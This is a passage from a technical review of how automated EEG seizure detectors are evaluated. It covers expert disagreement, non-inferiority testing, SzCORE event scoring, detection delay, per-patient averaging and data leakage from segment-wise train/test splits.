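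In *Seizure Detection*, 210 of the 411 events were marked by only one of the three experts, 68 by two and 133 by all three. Each expert therefore marked an average of (210 + 2 × 68 + 3 × 133) / 3, or about 248, events, of which about 178 were also marked by at least one other expert. A detector that marked exactly the 201 events marked by at least two experts would find, on average, about 178 of an expert's 248 events.

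| Reference standard | Seizures in it | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any expert marked it | 411 | 49% | 100% |
| One typical expert | 248 | 72% | 89% |
| At least two experts | 201 | 100% | 100% |
| All three experts | 133 | 100% | 66% |

The detector's output is identical in every row. (These figures pool all the seizures, so they are not directly comparable with the 78.2% for Persyst 14, which is an average over recordings.)

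Real detectors show the same shift. Persyst 14 had a sensitivity of 78% against individual experts but about 90% against events that two experts had agreed on. The experts' own average rose from 77% to 89%. Against events that all three had marked, Persyst 14 still found 90%, but its false alarms rose from 1.0 to 1.4 a day because an event that only two experts had marked now counted as false. Scoring against consensus therefore makes a detector look more sensitive but somewhat raises its false alarm rate. A study that also discards the disputed stretches avoids that increase.

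A sensitivity of 95% against a single reader should therefore raise questions. The recordings may contain only obvious seizures, or the detector may flag so much of the recording that it catches the doubtful events too. Or the same person may have labelled the training data, so that the network learned that person's labelling habits as well as how to recognize seizures.

### Testing whether a detector matches the experts

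If experts find only 77% of each other's seizures, a detector should not be expected to find 100%. A developer can instead use a non-inferiority test to try to show that the detector is no worse than an expert. The test needs a margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse", and Scheuer and colleagues based theirs on the experts' own disagreements. They measured how much pairs of experts differed on each recording and, by repeatedly resampling the recordings, set margins of 22 percentage points for sensitivity and 1.36 false alarms a day. They then calculated the same differences between the software and the experts. The software passed only if the whole confidence interval for each difference stayed within its margin.

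Persyst 14 passed. Persyst 13 failed on false alarms.

The margins are generous enough that a detector clearly worse than Persyst 14 could in principle pass given enough recordings, since a sensitivity 22 points below the experts' average would be 55%. The margin also widens as the experts disagree more, so a less consistent panel makes the test easier.

Persyst, which makes the software, partly funded the study and employed its first two authors. But the company took no part in collecting or marking the data, and the three readers had not worked on the algorithm. None of the 120 test recordings had been in the training set, which came from 764 other patients at about a dozen institutions.

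Persyst 14 lets the user choose a minimum seizure duration and a probability threshold. The researchers plotted its results at 27 combinations of these settings on the test recordings themselves, then used the one closest to the experts' marking styles, eight seconds and 0.8, for the final comparison. Jing's finding partly justifies this choice. If experts differ mainly in their thresholds, setting the software to a similar threshold is a reasonable way to test whether it can tell seizures from other activity as well as they can. But the comparison does not show how the software performs at a threshold fixed beforehand, which is what a hospital will use. With 120 recordings and so few settings, the inflation in measured performance is probably small, though only fresh recordings can show that. Other groups have since tested Persyst 14 on their own recordings. All 120 recordings came from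 one centre, and the readers had worked together for several years, which may have made their marks more alike.

### What a "statistical Turing test" proves

Scheuer and colleagues describe the result as passing a modified Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. They had earlier made a similar claim for the spike detector in Persyst 13. Westover, Halford and Bianchi (2017), in *What it should mean for an algorithm to pass a statistical Turing test*, accepted the idea of such a test but didn't think the evidence supported that claim. The spike detector study had only 40 patients, all chosen for frequent spikes, and three readers, all technicians. The company had selected the recordings, hired the readers and done the analysis, and the algorithm was secret. Westover and colleagues wanted at least 1,000 patients from more than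 one laboratory in a public database, and at least seven physicians whose reliability had been tested beforehand. The software's agreement with the experts would have to be at least as high as the experts' agreement with each other, with no margin for a shortfall.

The seizure study improved on the spike study by using physicians and three times as many recordings. But it still had three readers, and Westover and colleagues warned that the test can be artificially easy if three readers happen to disagree a lot.

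Kljajic and colleagues checked how well such tests work by simulating panels of 30 readers, some accurate and some deliberately inaccurate, and applying nine published or adapted tests to every reader. A good test should pass the accurate readers and fail the others. On their scale, a test that passed everyone would score 0.656. Tests that compare readers pair by pair, as Scheuer's does, scored between 0.658 and 0.690, so they barely distinguished the two groups. The best test, which replaced each reader in turn with the candidate and measured the average change in the whole panel's kappa, scored at least 0.964. This is a serious warning about pairwise tests, but it does not overturn the Persyst result, because the simulated tests used measures other than sensitivity and false alarms per day, and the simulation treated every moment as independent, with no sustained seizures. Two of the four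 researchers work for a company, CergenX.

In *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm for generalizability*, Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues (2022) tested a detector on 28 newborns and found it inferior to the experts. They retrained it with data from ten of the babies, tested it on the other 18 and called it non-inferior. The kappa between the two experts and the kappa between software and expert now differed by 0.077, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.232, and they counted any interval that included zero as a pass. Under that rule, a smaller study is more likely to succeed because its interval is wider. Their interval also includes a gap of 0.23, which would be large. An openly available detector of the same type, trained on 79 babies from Helsinki, failed the test that Kljajic and colleagues prefer, despite an earlier report of non-inferiority.

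Developers can also use the word "equivalent" too loosely. In *Assessing the Performance of a Reduced-Channel Electrographic Seizure Detection Algorithm*, Tosi, Frankel and colleagues (2025) report on a four-channel detector made by their employer, Epitel. They argue, reasonably, that consensus labels hide the differences between experts, so they use pairwise comparison instead. The detector found 77% of the experts' seizures, within the experts' own range of 69% to 88%. But it raised 4.8 false alarms a day, six times as many as the worst expert pairing, so their conclusion that it "approaches human expert performance" holds only for sensitivity.

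Even a valid pass shows only that, on average, replacing one of these readers with the software would leave overall agreement on these recordings about the same. Persyst 14's sensitivity on individual recordings ranged from 0% to 100%, as did every reader's, and a seizure that the whole panel missed isn't counted as a seizure in anyone's score.

### What a study should report about its labels

A reader can judge a detector's score only if the paper gives the following:

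- how many people marked the test recordings, their training, and whether any of them also labelled the training data or worked on the detector;
- what they had in front of them, including the channels, video, clinical notes and any software marks;
- the definition they followed, with the minimum duration and the gap that separates two seizures;
- whether they read whole recordings or selected clips, and whether they worked independently;
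- the rule for settling disagreements, and how much EEG the study discarded because of them;
- how many events had the support of one reader, two readers and so on;
- the readers' agreement with each other, in the same measures as the detector's results.

Publishing each reader's marks separately helps even more. The Helsinki newborn recordings come with three annotation files, as *A deep learning framework for epileptic seizure detection* describes, so Kljajic and colleagues could rescore an existing detector under a stricter test without having the EEGs reread.

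## Scoring detections as events

A study needs a rule for how closely a detection must match an expert's marking, because experts and detectors almost never mark the same start and end. The choice of rule can change the score a lot. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) ran SeizureTransformer on the 43 test patients of the Temple corpus. Its F1 score was 62% when they counted whole seizures and 46% when they counted seconds of seizure.

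### Counting seconds and counting seizures

Second-by-second scoring, which many papers call sample-based, epoch-based or window-based scoring, compares the expert's label with the detector's for each second of the recording. EPFL labels a second "seizure" if a seizure fills at least half of it. Dan and colleagues chose one-second intervals because they expect human annotators to be precise to about a second. The network can still classify windows of any length, as long as the software converts its output to one label per second.

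This method measures how much of the seizure time the detector caught. That is the useful measure in intensive care, where doctors want to know how many minutes of each hour a patient spends in seizure. But long seizures count for more than short ones. Suppose a patient has one seizure of five minutes and five seizures of 20 seconds. A detector that finds only the long one catches 300 of 400 seconds and scores 75%, although it misses five of the six seizures.

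Event scoring counts each seizure once, as found or missed, so the same detector scores 17%. Wards and epilepsy clinics usually want to know how many seizures the patient had, how many the detector missed, and how many false alarms it raised, and event scoring shows this. Dan and colleagues want studies to report both kinds of score, with event scores mainly for doctors and the other kind mainly for engineers.

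### The SzCORE rules

Scoring events requires more decisions than scoring seconds. SzCORE starts from the most lenient matching rule, which counts a detection as correct if it overlaps a reference seizure at all. One second of overlap with a two-minute seizure is enough. Dan and colleagues chose this rule to favour sensitivity.

SzCORE counts a detection as a hit even if it falls entirely outside the seizure, as long as it overlaps the period from 30 seconds before the reference onset to 60 seconds after the reference end. Seizures often build up and fade gradually, muscle artefacts can hide their boundaries, and detectors sometimes respond to subtle changes before the onset that the expert marked. A mark that starts a little early or runs a little long doesn't hinder a doctor reviewing the recording, and an early alarm may help the patient.

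SzCORE also merges events less than 90 seconds apart (the sum of the two tolerances), in both the experts' markings and the detector's output. Most seizures do not follow each other that quickly, so two marks this close together probably belong to the same seizure.

Events longer than five minutes become several events of at most five minutes each. Seizures rarely last that long, and doctors treat those that do as status epilepticus.

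Finally, the software adds up each patient's hits, misses and false alarms across all their recordings. It calculates sensitivity, precision, F1 and false alarms per day for each patient, then averages each measure across patients.

### One day scored both ways

Suppose experts mark three seizures in a 24-hour recording, at 02:00:00–02:01:30, 10:00:00–10:00:40 and 18:00:00–18:07:00. The detector produces five detections.

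| Reference event after merging and splitting | Detection | SzCORE result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00–02:01:30 | 02:00:50–02:01:00 | Hit, with ten seconds of overlap |
| 10:00:00–10:00:40 | 09:59:00–09:59:35 | Hit, because the last five seconds fall within the 30-second tolerance |
| None | 14:00:00–14:00:20 and 14:01:00–14:01:20 | One false alarm, because the gap between them is only 40 seconds |
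| 18:00:00–18:05:00 | 18:03:00–18:04:00 | Hit |
| 18:05:00–18:07:00 | None | Miss |

The seven-minute seizure counts twice, so there are four reference events. The detector has three hits, one miss and one false alarm, so its sensitivity, precision and F1 score are all 75%.

The same output looks poor when scored second by second. The experts marked 90 + 40 + 420 = 550 seconds of seizure. The detections last 145 seconds, and 70 of those seconds lie inside a seizure, ten at two o'clock and 60 in the evening. Sensitivity is 70/550, or 13%, and precision is 70/145, or 48%. Accuracy is above 99% because only 555 of the day's 86,400 labels are wrong.

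For offline review, the 75% figure is more accurate, since each hit would lead the doctor to the right few minutes of the recording. The detector would have been much less useful to a nurse relying on live alarms, because the alarm for the two o'clock seizure came 50 seconds after it began, and the alarm for the evening seizure came after three minutes.

### Merging comes before splitting

The order of splitting and merging changes the result. If the software split the seven-minute seizure first, it would then merge the two pieces again because there is no gap between them. The day would then have three reference events, and the detector would have found all of them.

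The scoring code, which EPFL distributes on PyPI as the Python library *timescoring*, merges events before it splits them. Published counts from Mohammadi and Zarei, who scored their recordings with the library, show this order. Their version of CHB-MIT has 198 seizures before this processing and 200 events after it. Merging can only lower the count, so some split pieces must have survived, and merging would have rejoined them if it came last.

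The 09:59 detection raises a different problem because it begins 30 seconds before the tolerance does. Dan and colleagues define a false alarm as a detection that overlaps no reference event, so this one counts only as a hit. However, the library's documentation describes the tolerance as an allowance on the start of an event "without counting a false detection". That could mean that a detection starting even earlier is both a hit and a false alarm. Precision in the example would then be three out of five, or 60%, with two false alarms a day instead of one. A developer can check by running a case like this through the installed version.

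### How lenient rules hide bad alarms

SzCORE accepts an alarm that starts 99 seconds after the onset of a 40-second seizure, almost a minute after the seizure has ended. It also gives a detector that marks two seconds of a four-minute seizure the same credit as one that marks all of it.

The tolerances also make chance detections more likely. They widen the window for detecting a one-minute seizure to two and a half minutes. A device that fired briefly at random 100 times a day would detect about 16% of such seizures, compared with 7% without the tolerances. At five alarms a day it would detect less than 1%, so chance matters mainly for detectors that fire often.

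Merging hides repeated false alarms and repeated seizures. If a detector sounds five ten-second alarms at 50-second intervals in a quiet patient, SzCORE counts one false alarm, but a nurse may have walked to the bed five times. Similarly, four 20-second seizures with a minute between them become one 260-second event, and a single brief detection anywhere in it gives a sensitivity of 100%. The effect is large in the Temple corpus, whose annotators start a new seizure whenever the discharge has stopped for more than three seconds. Merging reduces Mohammadi and Zarei's count for the test patients from 469 seizures to 340 events.

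A very noisy detector can benefit from firing more often, because SzCORE merges detections less than 90 seconds apart. A detector that fires for one second every 100 seconds produces 864 detections a day, and SzCORE counts each as a separate event. If it fires every 80 seconds instead, it produces 1,080 detections, but SzCORE merges them into one day-long event and splits that into 288 five-minute events.

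The example output on PyPI for *szcore-evaluation*, EPFL's program for scoring whole datasets, looks like a case of this. Event sensitivity is 100%, with 281 false alarms a day. Scored second by second, sensitivity is 8%, and the false marks total 9,792 seconds a day, or 11% of the time. So the detector marked seizure seconds no more often than other seconds, yet was credited with detecting every seizure. The challenge entry with 99% sensitivity had 290 false alarms a day, which is also suspiciously close to 288.

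Event sensitivity should always appear with the number of false alarms per day. A large gap between the event score and the second-by-second score is a good reason to look at the raw detections.

### Any-overlap and time-aligned scoring

Dan and colleagues call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic". They write that the values would ideally come from a specific use or from known uncertainty in the experts' markings. Responding promptly to an alarm requires strict timing, while offline review can tolerate much looser timing. They wanted one set of rules for many kinds of detector, and they expect some users to change the values. Users can adjust each of the four time limits and the minimum overlap in the library's settings.

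SzCORE is a version of any-overlap scoring, an older method that accepts overlap of any length. SzCORE adds tolerance, merging and splitting. Time-aligned event scoring, from the Temple group, gives partial credit instead. A detection that covers a quarter of a seizure earns a quarter of a hit, and the rest of the seizure counts as missed. The table applies each method to the 24-hour example.

| Method | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
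|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SzCORE | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Plain any-overlap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 40% |
| Time-aligned | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3 | 8% | 8% |
| Second by second | 70 s | 480 s | 75 s | 13% | 48% |

Under time-aligned scoring, the two o'clock detection counts as 10/90 of a hit and the evening one as 60/420, for a total of about 0.25. The method shows when detections are fragmentary, which SzCORE does not. But a detector that alarmed for the first 30 seconds of the evening seizure would get only 7% of a hit, even though that alarm is all a nurse needs. The score also depends heavily on where the expert marked the end of the seizure, which is often a matter of opinion. Time-aligned scoring suits a detector that has to measure how long seizures last, but it is too harsh for a bedside alarm.

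Scoring methods differ less when the detector is less erratic than the one in the invented example. In a sample report from NEDC (2021), the Temple group that maintains the TUH corpus, its software scores one detector against 679 seizures. The software finds 186 hits (27%) when it aligns the reference and detector labels in order, and 213 (31%) when it counts any overlap.

Researchers also have to decide how many missed seizures a false alarm is worth. F1 leaves this weighting implicit, but the 2020 Neureka challenge, a contest on Temple recordings, made it explicit in its scoring formula. Shah's *Validation of Temporal Scoring Metrics for Automatic Seizure Detection* describes the formula. A detector started with its sensitivity in percent and lost 2.5 points for each false alarm per 24 hours. It also lost up to 7.5 points depending on how many channels it used, with the maximum penalty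 for using all 19. Going from ten false alarms a day to six was therefore worth as much as ten points of sensitivity. The weighting is debatable, but because it is explicit, a hospital can judge whether it agrees.

### Detection delay

None of these event scores reflects how quickly an alarm came, so Mohammadi and Zarei measure onset delay, the start of the earliest matching detection minus the start of the seizure. The delay is negative when the detection starts before the seizure. The three hits in the example have delays of 50, −60 and 180 seconds, with a median of 50 seconds.

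Doctors treat a convulsive seizure as status epilepticus once it has lasted five minutes, so an alarm after three minutes leaves two minutes to act. Detection delay can also grow while event scores barely change. When Mohammadi and Zarei distorted recordings to mimic faulty electrodes, changed filters and other disturbances, the detectors took up to 62 seconds longer to flag the seizures they still found.

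A median delay covers only the seizures that the detector found. If a detector starts missing the seizures it used to detect late, its median improves even though the detector has become worse. Reporting the share of all seizures with an alarm within, say, 30 seconds avoids this, because missed seizures stay in the denominator. The researchers then have to decide how to score alarms that come before a seizure starts. A nurse who answered the 09:59 alarm would have found that the patient was not having a seizure and might have left before the seizure began.

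Calculating delays from the original markings and detections is safer than using the merged and split ones. An alarm at 18:06 would be six minutes late for the evening seizure, but only one minute late if the delay is measured from 18:05, where SzCORE splits the seizure in two. Merging can make a late alarm look early. If a detector raises a false alarm at 09:59:00–09:59:10 and then detects the ten o'clock seizure at 10:00:20, the two detections merge, and the alarm appears to come 60 seconds before the seizure instead of 20 seconds after it starts.

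An alarm would sound later than the start time in a detector's output file. SeizureTransformer's 60-second windows, for example, can delay the alarm by almost a minute, even if the file gives the onset exactly. For a live detector, the delay that matters runs from the seizure's onset to when the alarm reaches a person.

### Averaging over patients

Researchers can calculate a score for each patient and average the scores, as SzCORE does by default, or pool all the seizures and detections into a single score. The two results can differ widely when a few patients have most of the seizures, as in this invented example of three patients.

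| | Seizures | Found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Patient B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined, set to 0% | 0% |
| Patient C | 2 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Average over patients | | | | 47% | 33% | 36% |
| Pooled | 23 | 19 | 11 | 83% | 63% | 72% |

The pooled score mostly describes patient A. It gives the share of all seizures that the detector finds. The average over patients better predicts how the detector will do on a new patient, though a patient with a single seizure can only contribute a sensitivity of 0% or 100%. Mohammadi and Zarei pool their counts and warn that their results are not directly comparable with the challenge's, which are averages over patients. The *szcore-evaluation* program can compute either score, depending on a single setting, so citing SzCORE alone does not show which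 one a paper used.

A reader also can't calculate the average F1 from the average sensitivity and precision. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (de Rooij and Hunyadi, 2025) tested several models on SeizeIT1's behind-the-ear channels with the library's default settings. One model averaged 62% for sensitivity, 55% for precision and 46% for F1, but putting the first two averages into the F1 formula gives 58%. The average F1 is lower because some patients had high sensitivity but low precision, which gave them a low F1. The standard deviation of precision between patients was 42 percentage points.

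Precision cannot be calculated for a patient with no detections, such as patient B. In the 2025 challenge, Dan and colleagues set it to zero. Leaving patient B out would raise the average precision in the table from 33% to 50% with no change in the detector. This choice may explain a discrepancy in SeizureTransformer's published challenge results. *Large EEG-U-Transformer for Time-Step Level Detection Without Pre-Training* (2025), an early paper on the detector, reports a sensitivity of 37%, a precision of 45% and an F1 of 43%. Dan and colleagues report the same sensitivity but a precision of 29% and an F1 of 32%. Setting precision to zero for such patients, instead of leaving them out, would lower the average precision without changing sensitivity, but this explanation is unconfirmed.

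Setting precision to zero when there were no detections was reasonable in the challenge because every patient had at least one seizure, so a detector that reported nothing had missed seizures. In a patient without seizures, no detections is the correct result. If four of ten patients have seizures and a detector makes no mistakes, the zero rule gives it a mean precision of 40% across the ten patients. Sensitivity is undefined for the other six, who have no seizures to detect. A study that includes patients without seizures does better to average sensitivity over the patients who had seizures, report false alarms per day for all patients, and state how many patients had no detections.

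Even the number of false alarms per day depends on how it is averaged across patients. Suppose one patient has six false alarms in 18 hours and another has four in 96 hours. Their rates are eight and one per day, which average 4.5. Pooling the recordings instead gives ten alarms in 4.75 days, or 2.1 per day. Short recordings make the average of patients' rates especially unstable, because one false alarm in a patient with a single ten-minute recording amounts to 144 per day.

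## Splitting the data by patient

A detector's average performance across test patients predicts how it will do on a new patient only if the network did not train on data from any of the test patients. In many published studies, the network did train on such data because the researchers split the EEG recordings by window instead of by patient.

### Why windows from one patient resemble each other

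*Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG* (Kartali, Machidon and colleagues, 2026) lists brain anatomy, electrode placement, seizure shape and recording conditions among the things that differ from person to person. These stay roughly constant within one patient's recording, so two windows from the same patient tend to look more alike than windows from two different patients. Windows from the same seizure are the most alike, since they show the same discharge a second or two apart.

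A network can use this resemblance to learn the shape of a patient's seizures from some of them and then detect the others. It can also learn to recognise the patient or the recording, which helps when there is more seizure activity in some patients or recordings than in others. Neither ability helps it detect seizures in patients outside the training data.

A 60-second seizure can be cut into 40 windows of 1.5 seconds. If a program randomly divides all the windows in a dataset into ten groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, about 36 of the seizure's windows go into training and four into the test. The network is then tested on parts of a seizure after training on the rest of it.

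### Three patients with three windows each

Suppose patients A, B and C each contribute three windows. The researchers run three rounds, each time training on six windows and testing on three.

| Round | Test windows, segment-wise split | Test windows, patient-wise split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2, B1, C3 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 2 | A3, B2, C1 | B1, B2, B3 |
| 3 | A1, B3, C2 | C1, C2, C3 |

In round 1 of the segment-wise split, the network trains on A1, A3, B2, B3, C1 and C2, which include two windows from every patient in the test set. In round 1 of the patient-wise split, it trains only on B and C. Both splits test each window exactly once, in a round where the network has not trained on it. A paper that used the segment-wise split can therefore truthfully state that its test windows were unseen.

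### What the leak was worth on the Siena data

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the difference on the Siena dataset. They took all the seizure EEG from its 14 patients, about 47 minutes, and matched it patient by patient with the same amount of non-seizure EEG from the start of the recordings, so guessing would be right half the time. They cut the EEG into 1.5-second windows and turned each window into a colour image of each frequency's strength over time.

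Brookshire and colleagues used a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, that another group had published with a segment-wise split. They did not modify it and trained it for a fixed 70 passes through the data, so no test result could influence its design.

The network classified 79.1% of test windows correctly with a segment-wise split (95% confidence interval 78.8–79.4%) but 65.1% with a patient-wise split (61.3–69.1%). Its margin over the 50% expected from guessing fell by about half. The segment-wise interval is also misleadingly narrow. Because the same patients supply both training and test windows, it reflects almost none of the variation between patients.

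The same researchers ran a second experiment on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, with 49 patients who had dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Splitting the data by patient lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 53.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The drop was larger than in seizure detection because every window from one person has the same label, so a network that recognises the person from the training data can give the right diagnosis. In seizure detection, each patient has both seizure and non-seizure windows, so the network has to learn something about seizures, even if it applies only to that patient.

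Matching each patient's seizure and non-seizure minutes also meant that recognising the patient gave no hint about the label. Ordinary recordings don't have that balance, so the leak could raise scores more on them. *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset* (Ali, Angelova and Karmakar, 2024) reports a wider gap on CHB-MIT, using test data with 344 non-seizure windows for every seizure window. Its random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, found 91.9% of the seizure windows with a random split, 64.2% when the patients were divided into five groups, and 66.8% when one patient was left out at a time. But the dataset, the kind of model and the metric (sensitivity instead of accuracy) were also different, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra gap comes from the imbalance.

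The Siena experiment was small, using one network and about 95 minutes of EEG, with an average of just over three minutes of non-seizure EEG per patient. Windows from such a short stretch are probably more alike than windows from a whole day, which would favour the segment-wise split. The experiment also scored single windows, so it does not show how much the leak changes the number of seizures detected or false alarms raised. Brookshire and colleagues expect the size of the bias to vary with the number of patients and with how easily a network learns personal patterns. It is much more certain that the segment-wise split inflates scores than that it inflates them by 14 points.

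### Other leaks and how they show

Developers often overlap windows to get more training examples. Kartali and colleagues cut seizures into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by 80%. If they had split these windows randomly into ten groups, about 99% of the test windows would have had at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. They avoided this by keeping all of a patient's windows in the same group.

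Comparing the total length of the seizure windows with the amount of seizure in the recordings usually reveals overlap. Their dataset has about 113,000 windows, half of them seizure, which would be over 15 hours of seizure if the windows did not overlap. By Ali's count, CHB-MIT contains only 11,693 seconds of seizure, a little over three hours. A window count this high is a serious warning sign unless the study splits the data by patient, in which case it is harmless.

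**Oversampling before the split.** Seizure windows are rare, so developers copy them or blend real ones to create artificial ones. If a developer makes ten copies of each window and then splits the data at random, nearly every copy in the test set will have another copy of the same window in the training set. A sign of this problem is a methods section that describes balancing the classes before dividing the data.

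Balancing the test data distorts the score even when the data are split by patient. Kartali's network had a precision of 88% on balanced windows, before any clean-up of its output. On the continuous recordings its precision averaged 39%, although this was after smoothing the output and choosing a threshold for each patient.

Normalising or selecting features before the split can let the test patients influence the training data. This happens when a developer rescales all the recordings with one mean and standard deviation computed over every patient, though the effect is probably slight for simple rescaling. Kartali and colleagues instead rescale each recording by its own average, which passes no information between patients. But this method needs the whole recording, so a live detector can't use it.

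Selecting features matters more, because it uses the labels. Ali's study has 2,024 candidate features (92 measurements on each of 22 channels), and some will separate seizure from non-seizure in a particular set of patients by luck. If the test patients' data influence which features are chosen, these chance separations inflate the measured performance. In *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review of software for diagnosing epilepsy from short recordings, every study that selected features had this leak. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* describes the remedy, which is to divide the people first, select features on the training group alone, and then extract only those features from the test group.

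Ali and colleagues did not quite follow that order themselves. They ranked the features on a sample from five of the patients before dividing the patients, so data from some test patients slightly influenced which features they chose.

Some researchers split by recording, assigning whole files to training or testing. That keeps neighbouring windows together, but a patient with 30 one-hour files will have some in each set. In CHB-MIT, one patient's files follow each other closely, so a test file can begin where a training file ended. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *NeurDuo-EEG* that an earlier EEG model, CaMBRAIN, used a random split of this kind.

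Wang and colleagues also worked out how much a network could gain on CHB-MIT by recognising recordings, which a segment-wise split allows. They scored a hypothetical detector whose only input was whether a window's recording contained a seizure anywhere. Its AUROC was 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a random seizure window scores higher than a random non-seizure window. The detector's area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was only 0.024, against 0.0046 for guessing. A high AUROC on long recordings, reported without precision, may therefore reflect little more than this shortcut.

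In CHB-MIT, chb01 and chb21 are the same girl, but some studies treat them as two patients. Ali and colleagues count 24 subjects. In *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, Dana and Ahmed (2026) call their split strict although they treat the 24 folders as independent.

The duplicate had little effect in this case. Wang and colleagues also grouped by folder, and the girl was in both the training and test data in two of their five rounds. When they removed her windows from those tests, the area under the precision–recall curve changed by at most 0.018 for any detector, and the best detector's rose from 0.471 to 0.476. This is a rough estimate, because removing a patient also changes the mix of test data. A duplicate would matter more in a dataset of 14 patients.

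In a stacked detector, a second model combines the outputs of several first-stage models. Suppose a developer wants to test the second model on patient A after training it on first-stage outputs for patients B and C. If those outputs come from ordinary cross-validation across all three patients, the first-stage models that scored B were trained on A and C, and those that scored C were trained on A and B. A's labels have then influenced the second model's training data, even though none of A's windows appear in it. To prevent this, the developer has to build both stages from B and C alone.

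A cruder version of the mistake is to average the five networks from a five-fold cross-validation and test the average on the same patients, even though four of the five networks have trained on each patient.

Dana and Ahmed, whose stacked system forecasts seizures instead of detecting them, set the test patient aside first. They then divided the other patients' data into slices for training, calibration and combining the models. They discarded the windows at the boundaries between slices, which suggests that the same patients' recordings appeared in more than one slice. The system had 93% sensitivity and 0.95 false alarms an hour on the slice used for combining, but 73% sensitivity and 1.25 false alarms an hour on the held-out patients. Some of this decline in performance comes from choosing the settings on that same slice, but it still shows how poorly a split inside the development data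 can predict results on new patients.

Many recent detectors start from a network that someone else trained on a large collection of EEG. Wang and colleagues found that a released version of BIOT, one of the networks they compared, had been trained on CHB-MIT's seizure labels for cases 1 to 20. Those cases contain 87% of the seizure windows in their test. Splitting the data by patient during the final training can't undo this, so a reader has to look up what the original network was trained on.

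### How many studies leak

Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify a neurological or psychiatric condition. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. Of the 22 seizure papers in their table, five split by patient, 16 split by segment, and one was unclear.

The 16 studies classified as segment-wise probably include some that did nothing wrong. Brookshire and colleagues put a study in this group if its paper described cutting up the recordings but did not mention patients in the split, so a study that split by patient without reporting it would be included. They also included studies that trained a separate model for each patient, and they report that at least three of the 16 did so. Their search was not exhaustive.

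A 2025 review in *BioData Mining* by Geletaw Sahle Tegenaw, Hailin Song and Tomas Ward covered only seizure detection in newborns. Its supplement, *Data Leakage and Evaluation Practices in the existing EEG modeling literature* (2025), shows how the reviewers narrowed 145 records to 48 studies. They used the studies' descriptions to grade the risk of leakage.

| Risk | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| High | Cross-validation over windows or samples; random split of images made from the EEG; sliding windows cut across the whole dataset before the split |
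| Medium | An 80/20 random split of features or images, with no clear statement whether a patient can be on both sides |
| Low | Patient-wise groups, formed before feature extraction; overlapping windows and artificial examples only within the training data |

Song (2026), in *New publication in BioData Mining*, reports a high risk of leakage in 16.7% of the papers but 31.7% of the individual results. The 16.7% is much lower than Brookshire's count, partly because the review has a middle grade for unclear descriptions. Groups that work on newborns may also be more careful.

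The reviewers found that the way a study divided its data explained about 60% of the variation in leakage risk, which is expected because the risk grades largely describe that division. More usefully, they found that leakage risk explained about 20% of the variation in reported performance, so most of the difference between papers comes from other things, such as the dataset or the network. A paper with low leakage risk can still report an inflated score for a different reason.

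### Choosing a patient-wise scheme

Leave-one-patient-out testing, the extreme form of cross-validation, trains each model on every patient but one, which helps when the dataset is small. In Ali's study, the forests detected slightly more seizure windows with this method than with five groups, probably because each trained on 23 cases instead of about 19. The method requires one full training run per patient, which means 14 for Siena but 674 for the Temple corpus.

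In patient-wise k-fold testing, researchers have to check how the seizures are distributed across the folds, because some patients have many more seizures than others. In Ali's selection of CHB-MIT, one case has 27 of the 175 seizures and another has two.

Wang and colleagues first set aside two patients per round for validation. Some rounds had as few as 28 seizure windows to validate on, and two quite different networks scored below chance in those rounds and no others. They then switched to four validation patients, chosen so that the group held close to a fifth of the seizure windows, which gave them 77 to 91. Choosing patients this way uses the labels, but only to spread the seizures evenly, and the test patients stay out of training.

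With a fixed split, like the one in the Temple corpus, every detector is tested on the same patients, which makes comparisons much easier, and each needs to be trained only once. But the result depends on which patients happened to be in the test group, and it becomes less reliable as researchers keep tuning against that group.

With a few dozen patients, five or ten groups are usually a sensible compromise, and with several hundred a fixed split works well. In either case the paper should list which patients were in which group, so that readers can spot mistakes. The list from Kartali and colleagues appears to contain such a mistake, with chb07 in two test groups and chb05 in none.

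### A model for one patient

Training and testing on the same patient is legitimate if the detector is meant only for that patient and every test recording was made after the training recordings, as in the SzCORE procedure for personalised models.

Randomly shuffling one patient's windows is not a valid split, because the network can then train on nine tenths of a seizure and be tested on the remaining tenth. Holding out whole seizures without regard to their dates is better, but the network can still train on recordings made after the test seizure, which may reflect later changes in medication or in the state of the electrodes.

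A general detector that adapts to each patient also has to be scored only on data that wasn't used to adapt it. The Danish heartbeat study followed this rule when it set each patient's threshold. A developer who fine-tunes a network on a patient's first two seizures has to leave those two out of the score.

The claim should also be narrower, and a paper should not rank a personal model against detectors tested on new patients.

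### What strict splits yield on CHB-MIT

Ali and colleagues list earlier results on CHB-MIT. The eight studies that scored single windows without keeping patients apart report sensitivities of 96% to 99%. The nine results from studies that kept patients apart range from 56% to 97%, and six are at or below 85%. These studies chose different patients and recordings, so the split does not explain all of the difference.

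Kartali and colleagues also reran the public code of a 2025 detector on patients it had not trained on. The detector found 24% of the seizure windows.

The next table gives results for whole seizures from the two studies that tested nearly all the patients.

| Study and setting | Sensitivity | False alarms per hour | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, five groups | 72.6% | 5.32 | 128 |
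| Ali and colleagues, leave-one-patient-out | 75.3% | 4.79 | 115 |
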